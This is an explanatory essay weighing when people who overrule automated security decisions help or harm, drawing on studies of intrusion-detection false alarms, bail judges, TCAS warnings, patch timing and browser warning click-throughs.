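Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detection system. People tend to neglect the base rate, which here is the share of examined events that are attacks. Axelsson gave the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease, because so many healthy people take the test.

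For intrusion detection, Bayes' theorem gives

share of alarms that are real = (a × d) ÷ (a × d + (1 − a) × q)

where *a* is the share of events that are attacks, *d* is the detection rate and *q* is the false-alarm rate. If 100 out of a million events are attacks, a detector with a 99% detection rate catches 99 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it also raises 9,999 false alarms. For half of its alarms to be real, its false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 10,000.

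If software blocked something at each of those alarms, 99% of its blocks would be mistakes. People who reversed 60% of the mistaken blocks and 3% of the correct ones would make about 6,000 useful overrides and three harmful ones. Even if each harmful override caused 100 times as much harm as a useful one prevented, the overrides together would prevent far more harm than they caused. But people might not keep *f* at 3% when nearly every alarm they see is false.

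Staff whose overrides improve on a poor detector can therefore make a good detector's results worse. Staff could also wait before acting on an alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes such "waiting-time policies" because acting on every alarm is too costly when attackers are rare, and ignoring every alarm makes the detector useless. Waiting is more attractive when most alarms are false, but as the exponential example shows, its cost rises quickly if attackers are fast.

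### Experiments with people and AI

The examples so far used invented values for *h* and *f*. Researchers in other fields have measured similar quantities, but usually in studies where software recommends and a person decides, which isn't quite the same as a person overruling software that has already acted.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23. On tasks where participants chose from a fixed set of options, the shortfall was 0.27.

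The average combines gains and losses. The combination beat both people and the AI by 0.46 when people were better on their own, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after getting the AI's input, so one suggested explanation is that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

They illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks and an AI that was 73% accurate in each. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55% right, and people with the AI got 69%. On identifying birds, people alone got 81% right, and people with the AI got 90%. If a final answer that differs from the AI's counts as an override, then overrides introduced four more errors than they corrected for every 100 hotel reviews, and corrected 17 more than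 they introduced for every 100 birds.

This fits the formula well, but accuracy gives every mistake the same weight, so a security team can't use it to decide what to do when one mistake does 100 times as much harm as another. The results also varied widely between experiments. Explanations and confidence scores, which vendors often offer as the remedy, made no significant difference on average.

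Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Human-AI combinations again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone, so the second figure comes from a small part of the evidence. AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. The review also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to test older models than the ones people now use.

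The update found that combinations of people and AI did better when they divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that having a person second-guess an AI's complete decisions may be one of the less promising ways to use people.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

Bail judges are a closer match to security staff, since they are professionals who overrule an algorithm in real cases. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of misconduct (failing to appear in court or being arrested again before the case ended) and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

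A lenient judge and a strict one will see different amounts of misconduct even if they are equally good at predicting it. So the researchers compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants:

difference = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

Nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random within a shift, so the researchers could estimate this from the behavior of defendants whom more lenient judges released. If one judge releases almost everyone below a certain risk score, her results show roughly how all such defendants behave when released, including those a stricter colleague would have detained. Where no judge was that lenient, the researchers extrapolated from the data for the judges they had.

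On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, a 15% increase. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random ones.

Both groups overrode at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar in the data. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, and the worse ones put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more easily unsettled. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study, their release rate fell by up to about 12 percentage points after they heard about an unrelated defendant arrested for a serious violent crime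 while on release. An analyst who has just dealt with a ransomware attack might well react to the next alert in the same way.

An organisation would struggle to let only its best people override, because they are hard to identify. In this study, 10% of 62 judges is about six people, and the researchers say their estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to identify those six. Years of experience didn't distinguish them either, so seniority would have been a poor substitute. A security team with eight analysts and a few dozen overrides a year would find it even harder to identify its best people.

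Whether people override a recommendation also depends on who would take the blame for a bad outcome. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail decisions made with and without an explicit recommendation. A lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, notes that decisions changed even where the algorithm's predictions stayed the same. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of certain decisions for the judge. A judge who followed official advice is presumably easier to defend if a released defendant commits a crime.

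More scrutiny doesn't necessarily make people override more wisely. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain defendants, then returned to their usual rate afterwards. Defendants' misconduct barely changed, so the judges had probably made fewer useful overrides as well as fewer harmful ones.

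### Merchants with and without local knowledge

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, studied a car parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They raised it for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining products.

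A likely reason is that the tool has little sales history for a new product, while a merchant may have heard what garages are asking for. For an old product, the history probably covers most of what matters, and the merchant mainly adds noise. If that is right, overrides by security staff should help most where the software has little relevant data, such as the weeks after a merger or on a machine that hardly any other customer owns. Profit is a better measure than accuracy here because it weighs each mistake by its cost. Still, this is only one retailer, and a bad stocking decision rarely ruins the company.

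### Screeners who caught a faulty score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see whether people notice when a machine is wrong. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Starting in August 2016, a system showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records. It flagged the highest-risk cases as "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate one. For a while, the system displayed some wrong scores because it used incorrect inputs, often zeros where the records showed something else.

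*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that workers saw with the scores they should have seen in 11,802 referrals. Workers sent 66% of all flagged cases for investigation, but only 57% of those that should not have been flagged. They did better where the score was too low. Among cases showing a score of 11 to 15, they sent for investigation almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the rest. Investigators later opened a case for more than half of the underestimated group, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the workers had noticed real risks.

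The paper presents this as support for keeping people in the loop, which seems fair for the underestimated cases. The results for flagged cases are less encouraging. Workers overrode 43% of the mistaken flags and 34% of all flags, so if mistaken flags were a small minority, they overrode nearly as large a share of the correct ones. With *h* at 43%, *f* close to 34% and an error rate of 2%, a useful override would have to prevent almost 39 times as much harm as a harmful one caused for the overrides to break even. This calculation probably makes the workers look worse than they were, because the score was only one consideration and a worker could have good reasons to leave a correctly flagged case alone.

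The workers caught some of the wrong scores because they could still see the original records, which were correct even when the score was not, and because they had learned the job before the tool existed. The study doesn't show whether workers hired later would have done as well. The fault was also easy to spot, since anyone who opened the file could see that the family's history wasn't blank. A security analyst has the same chance to catch an error if the logs are sound and the software has misread them, but not if the intruder has deleted the logs.

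### Pilots and collision warnings

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders. If two aircraft get too close, their systems coordinate to issue each crew a "resolution advisory", instructing one to climb and the other to descend. At cruising altitude the advisories come about 35 seconds before the closest approach, which leaves the crews no time to discuss them.

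On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 were converging at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller in Zurich noticed late and told the Tupolev to descend. TCAS then told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew kept descending and, according to Learmount, ignored a further advisory to increase their climb. The aircraft collided and all 71 people on board died.

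In the Überlingen collision, often cited to show that crews should trust the machine, the Tupolev crew had two conflicting instructions and unclear rules about which to follow. This is rather different from overruling a machine on a hunch. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators, BFU, lists the crew's manoeuvre as an immediate cause, alongside the controller's late instruction. It also lists the regulations on TCAS, which were incomplete and partly contradictory, as a cause. The Zurich control centre had for years tolerated leaving one controller on duty at night while the other rested, and controllers in Karlsruhe who saw the danger tried to phone Zurich eleven times without getting through.

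The simple formula leaves out coordination between machines, which mattered in this accident. Descending might have been safe for the Tupolev if the other system hadn't instructed the Boeing's crew to descend too. When machines coordinate their decisions, the harm from overriding one depends on what the others are doing, which the person overriding it may not know. An administrator who reopens a connection that several security tools closed together could be in the same position.

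Judging how often crews disregard TCAS, and whether they are usually wrong to, requires data from many flights, not one crash. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) checked 1,176 advisories using 12 months of European radar data, covering over nine million flight hours. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA* (Drozdowski and Michalski) reported that, by one measure, crews followed only 38% of the advisories. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder to pilots and controllers, adds that in 34% the aircraft moved in the opposite direction to the one advised.

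These figures overstate how often pilots deliberately overrule the system. The researchers first checked each aircraft after eight seconds. A pilot flying level who takes the standard five seconds to react needs about three more to reach the required rate of descent, so even a prompt response could fail this check. Compliance was much higher when measured at 12 seconds, although almost a third of advisories still weren't flown correctly. *TCAS RA Survey* estimates from pilots' own reports that they don't follow about 11% of advisories. The most common reason, in 45% of those events, was that they had seen the other aircraft or were avoiding it by eye.

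A pilot who can see the other aircraft has information that TCAS lacks, and this must sometimes justify ignoring the system. But it doesn't tell the pilot what the other crew is about to do. In the radar data, aircraft that followed their advisories ended up further apart vertically, while those that didn't ended up closer. According to FlightGlobal, Eurocontrol itself cautioned that the study was "not well placed" to measure the effect on safety directly. The evidence supports following TCAS as a general rule more strongly than it supports any particular estimate of harmful overrides.

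### An opponent who adapts

Attackers, unlike birds, change their methods to exploit weaknesses in the software or the staff, so *e*, *h* and *f* can shift as soon as someone finds one.

In the first example, people overturned 3% of right decisions. Suppose 100 of the 9,800 right decisions had stopped an attack, and that attackers learn to talk the help desk into reversing half of them. Harmful overrides rise only from 294 to 341, so the average *f* rises to about 3.5%, which would look almost normal. But the number of released attacks rises from three to 50, and these are by far the most damaging mistakes. To know whether its overrides are safe, a team should therefore measure *f* separately for attacks, even though it will have few cases to measure.

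Attackers can adapt to the software as well. Someone who has a copy of a detector can keep altering a malicious program until the detector misses it. The detector's error rate on that program is then 100%, regardless of its earlier test results. The break-even ratios above are based on a stable error rate, so they understate the value of human overrides when such an attack begins.

The studies of judges and pilots also depend on circumstances that an attacker can avoid. A defendant in the bail study couldn't choose the judge or ask for another hearing five minutes later, but an impostor turned away by one help-desk worker can call back and try another. If each worker wrongly agrees 3% of the time and the calls are independent, an impostor who calls ten times has a 26% chance of getting through.

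## What happens when people change or refuse automated patching and configuration?

Researchers have counted large numbers of mistakes in computer settings over several decades, but people wrote those settings by hand. The evidence about overrides comes from people who edit settings that software manages, or who delay or refuse changes it would otherwise make.

### Settings that people write by hand

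In *Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?*, Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson (2003) studied more than a hundred failures at three large internet services. They traced each failure to the first component that went wrong, counting human operators as a component. Operator error was the leading cause at two of the services, and network problems caused 76% of failures at the third. More than half of the operator errors at each service were configuration errors, and most happened during routine changes such as replacing hardware or installing new software.

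Hardware and software failed more often than operators made mistakes, but spare machines usually took over before users noticed. They helped less with operator errors, because operators tended to edit files that all or much of the service depended on. Software that sends one setting to every machine at once creates the same risk. The researchers left out break-ins, which the three services had recorded inconsistently, so their results cover only downtime.

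*A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2004) checked 37 sets of firewall rules from 2000 and 2001 for 12 mistakes, and found nine of the mistakes in more than half of the firewalls. *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2010) checked 84 sets from 2003 to 2005, covering firewalls from two manufacturers, for 36 mistakes. It found that 42% of the rule sets let outsiders reach Windows file and printer sharing services, which several internet worms had used to spread.

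Complicated firewalls had more mistakes. Wool measured the complexity of one manufacturer's firewalls as

complexity = (rules × network connections) + named network objects

and used a comparable measure, based on the length of the configuration file, for the other's. Across both, the number of mistakes was roughly 8 × log₁₀(complexity) − 10. A firewall with 100 rules, four connections and 600 objects has a complexity of 1,000, so the formula predicts 14 mistakes out of a possible 36.

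Wool concludes that a company should buy a separate firewall for a new part of its network instead of adding rules to the old one. His formula doesn't clearly support this. Two firewalls, each with a complexity of 500, would have about 11.6 mistakes each, or 23 altogether. The extra mistakes might be acceptable, though, because each would expose a smaller network.

The 42% figure has circulated without its context. flyingpenguin's *Firewall Rule Complexity Studies*, a blog post, objects that it comes from a small number of unidentified organisations and that Wool's company sells software for analysing firewall rules. Wool warned that the organisations were not a random sample, since they had all been willing to pay for such software, and that their firewalls might have been unusually bad. The figure represents about 35 firewalls, all examined more than 20 years ago. Wool judged them against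 general guidelines without interviewing the administrators, so some of the "mistakes" may have been deliberate.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, contributed by almost a hundred organisations, and puts 8% of them in a category called "Miscellaneous Errors". The share was 12% in the 2025 edition and 25% in the 2024 edition. The 2026 edition covers more breaches than any before it, so the share may have fallen because other categories grew faster, not because people now make fewer mistakes.

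Misconfiguration is only part of the 8%. In healthcare, according to Becker's Hospital Review, the most common errors in the Verizon data were sending information to the wrong person, losing devices and misconfiguration. But Verizon may classify a break-in through a badly configured firewall as an intrusion, which the 8% would leave out. Verizon's figure of 62% for breaches involving a "human element" includes cases where an attacker tricked someone, so it doesn't measure the share of breaches that bad settings caused, let alone the share that overrides caused.

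All this is a fairly good argument for letting software write or check more of the rules.

### Safer defaults and the people who leave them

Changing a secure default is an override. Wool's first study includes a small test of how defaults affect mistakes. In version 4.1 of its firewall software, Check Point switched off three risky options by default and added a setup wizard that could prevent two more of the 12 mistakes. Firewalls with older versions averaged 9.63 mistakes, and those with version 4.1 or later averaged 7.17.

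The changes could have prevented five mistakes, and the improvement was about half that. Wool thinks this is probably because administrators who upgraded an existing firewall kept their old settings, so only new installations or newly written policies got the full benefit. The comparison is weak because only eight of the 37 firewalls ran the older versions. Newer software made no significant difference in his second study, but there he counted mistakes that didn't depend on one manufacturer's options, and default settings can do little about rules that each company has to write for itself.

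*Out of the Loop* (Wash, Rader and colleagues, 2014) cites measurements from 2006 of computers running Windows XP. Microsoft had made automatic installation of updates the default in Service Pack 2, a large free update to the system. Only 5% of computers with Service Pack 1 were fully up to date, compared with 90% of those with Service Pack 2. But people still using Service Pack 1 had already failed to install one very important update, Service Pack 2 itself, so some of the gap must reflect differences between the people in the two groups.

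The same problem affects Microsoft's figures for sign-in security. In 2022 the company said that organisations using its "security defaults", a basic package that includes a second proof of identity at sign-in, suffered 80% less compromise than its customers overall. Microsoft first switched the package on for new organisations, which are probably smaller than average and have less old equipment. Customers also have to switch it off before they can write their own sign-in rules, so the organisations without it include some with stricter protection and some with almost none.

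Comparing organisations that keep a default with those that opt out can exaggerate how much the default protects them, because the two groups may differ in other ways. Suppose attackers break into 1% of those that keep it and 5% of those that opt out, which are mostly large companies. If attackers would have broken into 4% of the second group even with the default on, keeping it would have cut that group's risk by only a fifth, not the 80% that the comparison suggests. A fairer test would compare organisations that signed up just before Microsoft changed the default with those that signed up just after, since the two groups should be much alike apart from the setting they started with.

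Exceptions that nobody removes also do harm by adding to drift, the gradual departure of an organisation's settings from the version it manages centrally. Verizon's data give some idea of how long bad settings can last. Companies' suppliers fixed half of the problems with missing or weak sign-in checks in their cloud accounts within a month, but took almost eight months to fix half of the problems with weak passwords and badly set permissions.

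If staff add 20 exceptions a month and remove them at a steady rate, with half gone after one month, about 29 will be open at any time. If it takes eight months to remove half, about 230 will be open, even though staff create them just as carefully. An exception that was useful when someone made it can become harmful later. Verizon doesn't separate settings that someone changed from settings that were never right, so we can't tell from its data how much of the problem comes from overrides.

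### What 37 Windows users wanted and what they got

The most direct evidence about updates comes from Wash and his colleagues' own study. They recruited 37 graduate students at a large university in the American Midwest, excluding mathematicians, engineers and anyone with formal training in managing computers. Each student brought in a laptop running Windows 7. The researchers asked how the students thought their laptops were handling updates and how they wanted them handled, then ran a script that collected each laptop's settings and update logs.

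By default, Windows 7 downloaded updates, told the user about them and scheduled them for 3 a.m. the next day. If the user didn't install them sooner, the computer installed them then, or when someone next switched it on, and restarted if necessary. A user at the computer could postpone the restart by ten minutes, one hour or four hours at a time, but could not cancel it.

Twenty-eight of the 37 misunderstood some part of how their computers handled updates. Fourteen who had the default setting thought Windows only notified them of updates, when it was also installing them. A student whom the researchers call Will believed he had turned off automatic updates, which had slowed his computer badly, but his laptop still had the default setting and every available update. Another, Nicole, thought automatic updates were on when they were off.

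Wash and colleagues could establish the intentions of 35 students. Fourteen got what they wanted. Nine had computers that were less secure than they intended, and 12 had computers that were more secure, so those 12 would have weakened their security if they had carried out their intentions.

If better design let all 21 people do what they intended, nine would be safer and 12 less safe. These counts don't show that confusing software protects people overall, because the cases differ a lot in importance. Three of the nine had almost no updates installed, which may have left them exposed for months. The other six kept intending to install updates at a convenient moment, but the computer usually installed them first, so the delay was perhaps a night. Among the 12, two wanted to turn automatic updates off altogether, while a student called James only wanted to finish a film first and installed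 everything within a day.

Six students in the study had changed the default update setting, which makes them its closest equivalent to people who override automatic patching. Three had chosen to receive notifications because they hated forced restarts, and they installed updates by hand, though more slowly than the most diligent users. The other three intended to stay up to date but had hardly any updates installed. One of the six may have been using a separate updating tool for pirated copies of Windows. An average for "people who opt out" would combine people who deliberately chose to restart later with people who had switched off automatic updates by accident or forgotten about the setting.

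Wash and his co-authors suspect that automation caused much of the confusion by giving people too little practice, much like the irony Bainbridge described. That is plausible, but all 37 students used Windows 7, and the study had no comparison group that updated by hand. Some students who understood the system perfectly still failed to do what they intended, and some who misunderstood it got what they wanted. The researchers acknowledge that their sample was small and unrepresentative, and Windows 7 is now old.

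They also counted earlier installation as more secure in every case. That is reasonable if updates work, but it means the study could not have shown that delaying an update was ever useful.

### Why people put off updates

Vaniea, Rader and Wash (2014), in *Betrayed By Updates*, interviewed non-expert Windows users and found that after a bad experience with an update, they often decided against future ones, including ones that mattered for security. The bad experience could be as minor as an unwelcome change to a program's appearance. Vaniea and Rashidi, in *Tales of Software Updates*, also describe people avoiding updates that might bring changes they don't want.

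A vendor that moves a popular button in an update may do more harm to security than it realises. If the change annoys 1% of a million users enough to turn off updates, 10,000 computers will miss the next urgent fix. These overrides are harmful, but the vendor helped cause them and could prevent some by releasing security fixes separately from new features.

Administrators have several reasons to delay or refuse automated updates. Many test updates before installing them, and regulators require some medical systems to keep a certified configuration. Administrators also know that a failed update will cause them trouble immediately, while the attack it might have prevented may never come. Shostack, in *Microsoft and Security*, adds that administrators remember bad patches and forget good ones. An administrator who relies on memory will probably overestimate how often patches fail.

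The delays are long. Verizon looked at how organisations handled flaws on a US government list of those that attackers are known to exploit. Organisations completely fixed only 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43. Attackers had already used these flaws, so a low risk of attack can't explain the delays.

But much of this delay may come from backlogs and oversights rather than decisions to wait. The typical organisation had 50% more of these flaws to fix than in the previous year, and one forgotten server is enough to stop a flaw from counting as completely fixed. Automatic installation would probably help a team that hasn't reached an update, but if the team has looked at the update and decided to wait, the benefit depends on whether waiting was worth it.

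### How long should an administrator wait?

Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, tried to calculate the right delay. The chance that a patch has an undiscovered fault falls with time, because other people install it and report problems. Meanwhile, the chance that an attacker will exploit the flaw rises. They advise installing the patch as soon as

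(chance of a faulty patch × cost of recovering from it) + cost of installing ≤ chance of a breach × cost of a breach

To estimate how often patches are faulty, researchers examined 136 entries in a public list of security flaws from 1999 to 2001. Vendors had issued patches for 112 of them and later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches, or about 18%. Half of the faults were found within 17.5 days, although one took 500. The researchers had no good figures for the chance of a breach, which varies from site to site. They advised waiting either 10 or 30 days before applying a patch, because the rate at which faults were discovered slowed noticeably after each of those points.

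A revised patch is not necessarily disastrous. The researchers classed one Microsoft patch as faulty for all of its first six months, although it was harmless for four months before it conflicted with a later update. Shostack, one of the researchers, noted that they hadn't compared how serious the faults were.

Beattie and his co-authors say that the best time to patch is when the two risks are equal, but this isn't generally when their total is lowest. The total is lowest when one more day of waiting would add as much expected loss from attacks as it would remove from faulty patches. If the risk of attack is already growing faster than the risk of a fault is shrinking, waiting for the two to become equal increases the total.

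The difference matters more now that attackers move faster. According to ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), a summary of Verizon's findings, they can compromise systems within hours where they used to need months. Suppose a faulty patch costs $1,000 to put right and a breach costs $10,000. Once attacks begin, an unpatched computer has a 0.1% chance of a breach each day. If 18% of patches are faulty and half of the remaining faults come to light every 17.5 days, the expected losses are roughly as follows, leaving out the cost of installing the patch:

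| When the administrator patches | Attacks begin after 30 days | Attacks begin at once |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | $179 | $179 |
| Day 10 | $120 | $220 |
| Day 30 | $54 | $350 |
| Day 43 | $162 | $453 |

Waiting 30 days is the best of these choices if attackers are slow, but costs almost twice as much as patching immediately if they are fast. With fast attackers, the two risks become equal at about day 11, when the expected loss is about $225, so following the original rule would be worse than not waiting at all. Waiting 43 days, Verizon's median, is a poor choice in both cases.

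The costs and the daily risk are invented, and the figures for faulty patches are more than 20 years old. Vendors now get reports from millions of computers on the first day, so they may detect a bad update much sooner. CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024, for example, crashed computers around the world within hours. Suppose instead that only 2% of patches are faulty and half of the remaining faults are found each day. If attacks begin at once, the expected loss is about $20 whether you patch immediately or after one day, but about $296 if you wait 30 days. If the computer is well protected and its daily risk is only 0.01%, the best delay is about four days, which cuts the expected loss from $20 to about $5.

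Administrators who hold back an update for a day or two may well be right, even against fast attackers. A month's delay is much harder to defend, because nearly all the benefit of waiting comes in the first few days. Refusing an update permanently is worse still in this model, since the risk of a breach keeps growing after there is almost nothing left to learn about the patch. An exception would be an update known to break something the organisation can't do without, but the organisation would then need some other protection against the flaw.

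People usually judge delays of a few hours too harshly. At the 0.1% daily risk in the table, postponing a restart for four hours adds less than $2 to the expected loss, so it makes sense to postpone one during a sales presentation. If attackers are already hitting every exposed server they can find and the daily risk is 10%, the same delay adds about $167, and postponing is worthwhile only if interrupting the presentation would cost more than that.

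Waiting to install a patch helps only because other people install it sooner and run into its faults. Beattie and colleagues joke in a footnote that their advice would become much less effective if everyone followed it, but that they don't expect everyone to listen. If all administrators waited ten days, many faults would first appear on day ten. A staged rollout avoids this by choosing some computers to update first. The delay can then be part of the automated schedule, and an administrator who postpones the update again may gain little from the extra wait.

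### Certificates that expire in 47 days

The web industry is making manual renewal of website certificates impractical by shortening their lifetimes. A certificate is a file that lets a website prove to a browser that it controls its own name. If it expires, visitors get a warning instead of the page. The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate issuers and browser makers agree on common rules, voted in April 2025 to cut the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47 in stages. The limit fell to 200 days in March 2026, and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029.

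The main security argument for shorter certificate lifetimes is that the information in a certificate goes out of date. A company may lose control of a domain, or someone may steal the certificate's private key, and browsers don't reliably learn that an issuer has cancelled a certificate. A shorter lifetime gives a thief less time to use the key.

The rule allows companies to renew certificates by hand, but most companies with 500 certificates will have to automate. If such a company renews each certificate at the last moment, it has about 460 renewals a year under the old limit and would have almost 3,900 under the new one. If its staff forget one renewal in 200, outages would rise from about two a year to 19.

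This mainly replaces work that people do by hand, so it isn't evidence that overriding renewal software is harmful. A company can still choose its issuer, replace a certificate early or switch the software off. The difference is in how soon it discovers a mistake. Visitors will see warnings within 47 days if somebody switches off renewal and forgets about it, but if somebody switches off patching, as happened on Nicole's laptop, everything may appear to work normally until an intruder gets in.

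Shorter certificate lifetimes also leave less time to repair the automation when it fails. Software that renews a 47-day certificate after 30 days gives staff 17 days to notice a failure and fix it. A company that used to renew its 398-day certificates two months early had about 60 days, and probably employed someone who remembered how to renew them by hand.

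## What happens when people overrule blocks, warnings and alerts?

Most browser warnings about expired certificates let visitors override the block and continue to the page. Browser makers can count millions of these overrides, so there is much better data on them than on overrides inside security teams.

### Clicking through browser warnings

Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, counted what Chrome and Firefox users did after more than 25 million warnings in the spring and summer of 2013. Some warnings were about malware or phishing (fake sites that steal passwords), and others were about certificates that the browser couldn't verify. Users clicked through these shares of them:

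| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Laboratory studies led many specialists to expect users to ignore almost any warning. In one, 90% of people using Internet Explorer 7 continued to their bank's website after a certificate warning. But when other researchers repeated that study, over 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Akhawe and Felt studied normal browsing, but only by people who had agreed to share usage data.

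The malware and phishing warnings came from a Google list of dangerous sites, which contained very few mistakes. Nearly all overrides of these warnings were therefore harmful, even if some were understandable. Chrome blocked a whole page if any part of it, such as an advertisement, came from a listed site, so people sometimes saw the warning on a site they had trusted for years.

Technical skill doesn't seem to have helped much. Linux users, who tend to know more about computers, clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. Linux's lower exposure to malware doesn't explain the gap, because people can type a password into a fake site on any operating system. The pattern reversed for Chrome's malware warnings, which Windows users ignored at a higher rate than Linux users did.

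Certificate warnings are harder to judge, because the browser usually can't tell an attack from an administrator's mistake. Acer, Stark and colleagues (2017), in *Where the Wild Warnings Are*, looked for the causes of 361 million certificate errors that Chrome users reported over a year. Their software found a harmless cause for about 63% of the reports. On Windows, a third of all reports came from computers whose clocks were wrong. On Android, more than a third came from websites that sent an incomplete set of certificates. A bug in Avast, an antivirus program, once caused about 1.5 million false warnings a week. Governments ran 65 of the 100 sites whose own mistakes produced the most reports, which could teach people to click through warnings on government sites.

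Most of the other 37% of reports were probably harmless too, but the data can't show how many attacks there were. An attacker who controls someone's connection can also stop the report from reaching Google.

Whether clicking through is sensible depends on that missing number, the share of warnings that are real attacks. Suppose a useful override saves a visitor $1 of trouble and a harmful one costs $5,000. If one warning in 10,000 is a real attack, people who click through 70% of warnings at random save about $7,000 per 10,000 warnings and lose an average of $3,500. If ten in 10,000 are real, they still save about $7,000 but lose $35,000. They break even at about one attack in 5,000 warnings. A 70% override rate could therefore be reasonable, even among people who understand nothing about certificates, or it could lose them far more than it saves.

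Clicking through a certificate warning also affects other visitors. If everyone left the site when they saw the warning, its owner would have a strong reason to fix the certificate, and each person who clicks through weakens that reason a little. This is one argument for discouraging people from overriding even false warnings.

The click-through rate also depends on how often the software shows a warning. In 2013 Firefox saved a user's exception for a site by default and Chrome didn't. In Akhawe and Felt's example, someone leaves one faulty site but visits another nine times. Her click-through rate would be 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome, although she did the same thing in both. Chrome also didn't let users override warnings on some important sites, such as PayPal. Firefox users could click through on more of these sites but were probably reluctant to, which may have lowered Firefox's rate.

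These figures are old, and the warnings have changed. By 2017, according to Acer and colleagues, redesigned warnings had persuaded more people to turn back. The researchers then made four changes to Chrome that they expected to replace about a quarter of the remaining certificate warnings with something more useful, such as telling people to correct their clocks. This seems better than trying to get more people to obey warnings, because it removes overrides that were useful but shouldn't have been necessary.

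### Alerts that nobody acts on

Analysts in a security operations centre often receive alerts about activity the software hasn't blocked. Ignoring one of these alerts isn't an override, because the software hasn't made a decision for the analyst to reverse, but it can do just as much damage if the threat is real.

The detector in the earlier base-rate example raised 99 real alarms and 9,999 false ones per million events. At a company with a million events a day, 20 analysts working eight-hour shifts and spending ten minutes on each alert can examine 960 of the 10,098 alerts. If they choose at random, they will reach about nine of the 99 attacks. Working harder won't close a gap that large, so they need fewer false alarms, a better way to choose alerts, or software that handles some of them automatically.

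Most published figures for the share of alerts that nobody examines come from surveys by companies that sell alert-sorting tools. Analysts answering these surveys can estimate how many alerts their team skipped, but they can't know how many of those were attacks.

In many false positives, the software correctly identifies what happened but wrongly treats it as a threat. For example, it may detect a password-testing program and treat the administrator running it as an intruder. Detecting such programs more accurately would not prevent the alert, but someone who knows about the test can dismiss it in seconds.

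Repeated false alarms can change an analyst's behaviour in two ways. After 100 false alarms from the same rule and no real ones, the analyst may reasonably conclude that the next one is probably false too, although it might still deserve a look if an attack would cost thousands of times as much as looking. The analyst may also stop reading the alerts properly and no longer notice when one is different. A manager who sees only that the analyst closed the alert can't tell which happened.

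Hackers who broke into Neiman Marcus, an American retailer, set off almost 60,000 alarms that staff took for false positives, according to *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014). The later alarms may have done very little to improve the chances of stopping the theft, because an alarm that repeats thousands of times can look more like a faulty sensor than an intruder.

### Target, 2013

In late 2013, thieves stole 40 million card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million customers from Target, another American retailer. The best-known official account is the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). Committee staff wrote it from press reports and outside experts' analyses before Target had finished its own investigation, so some details may be wrong.

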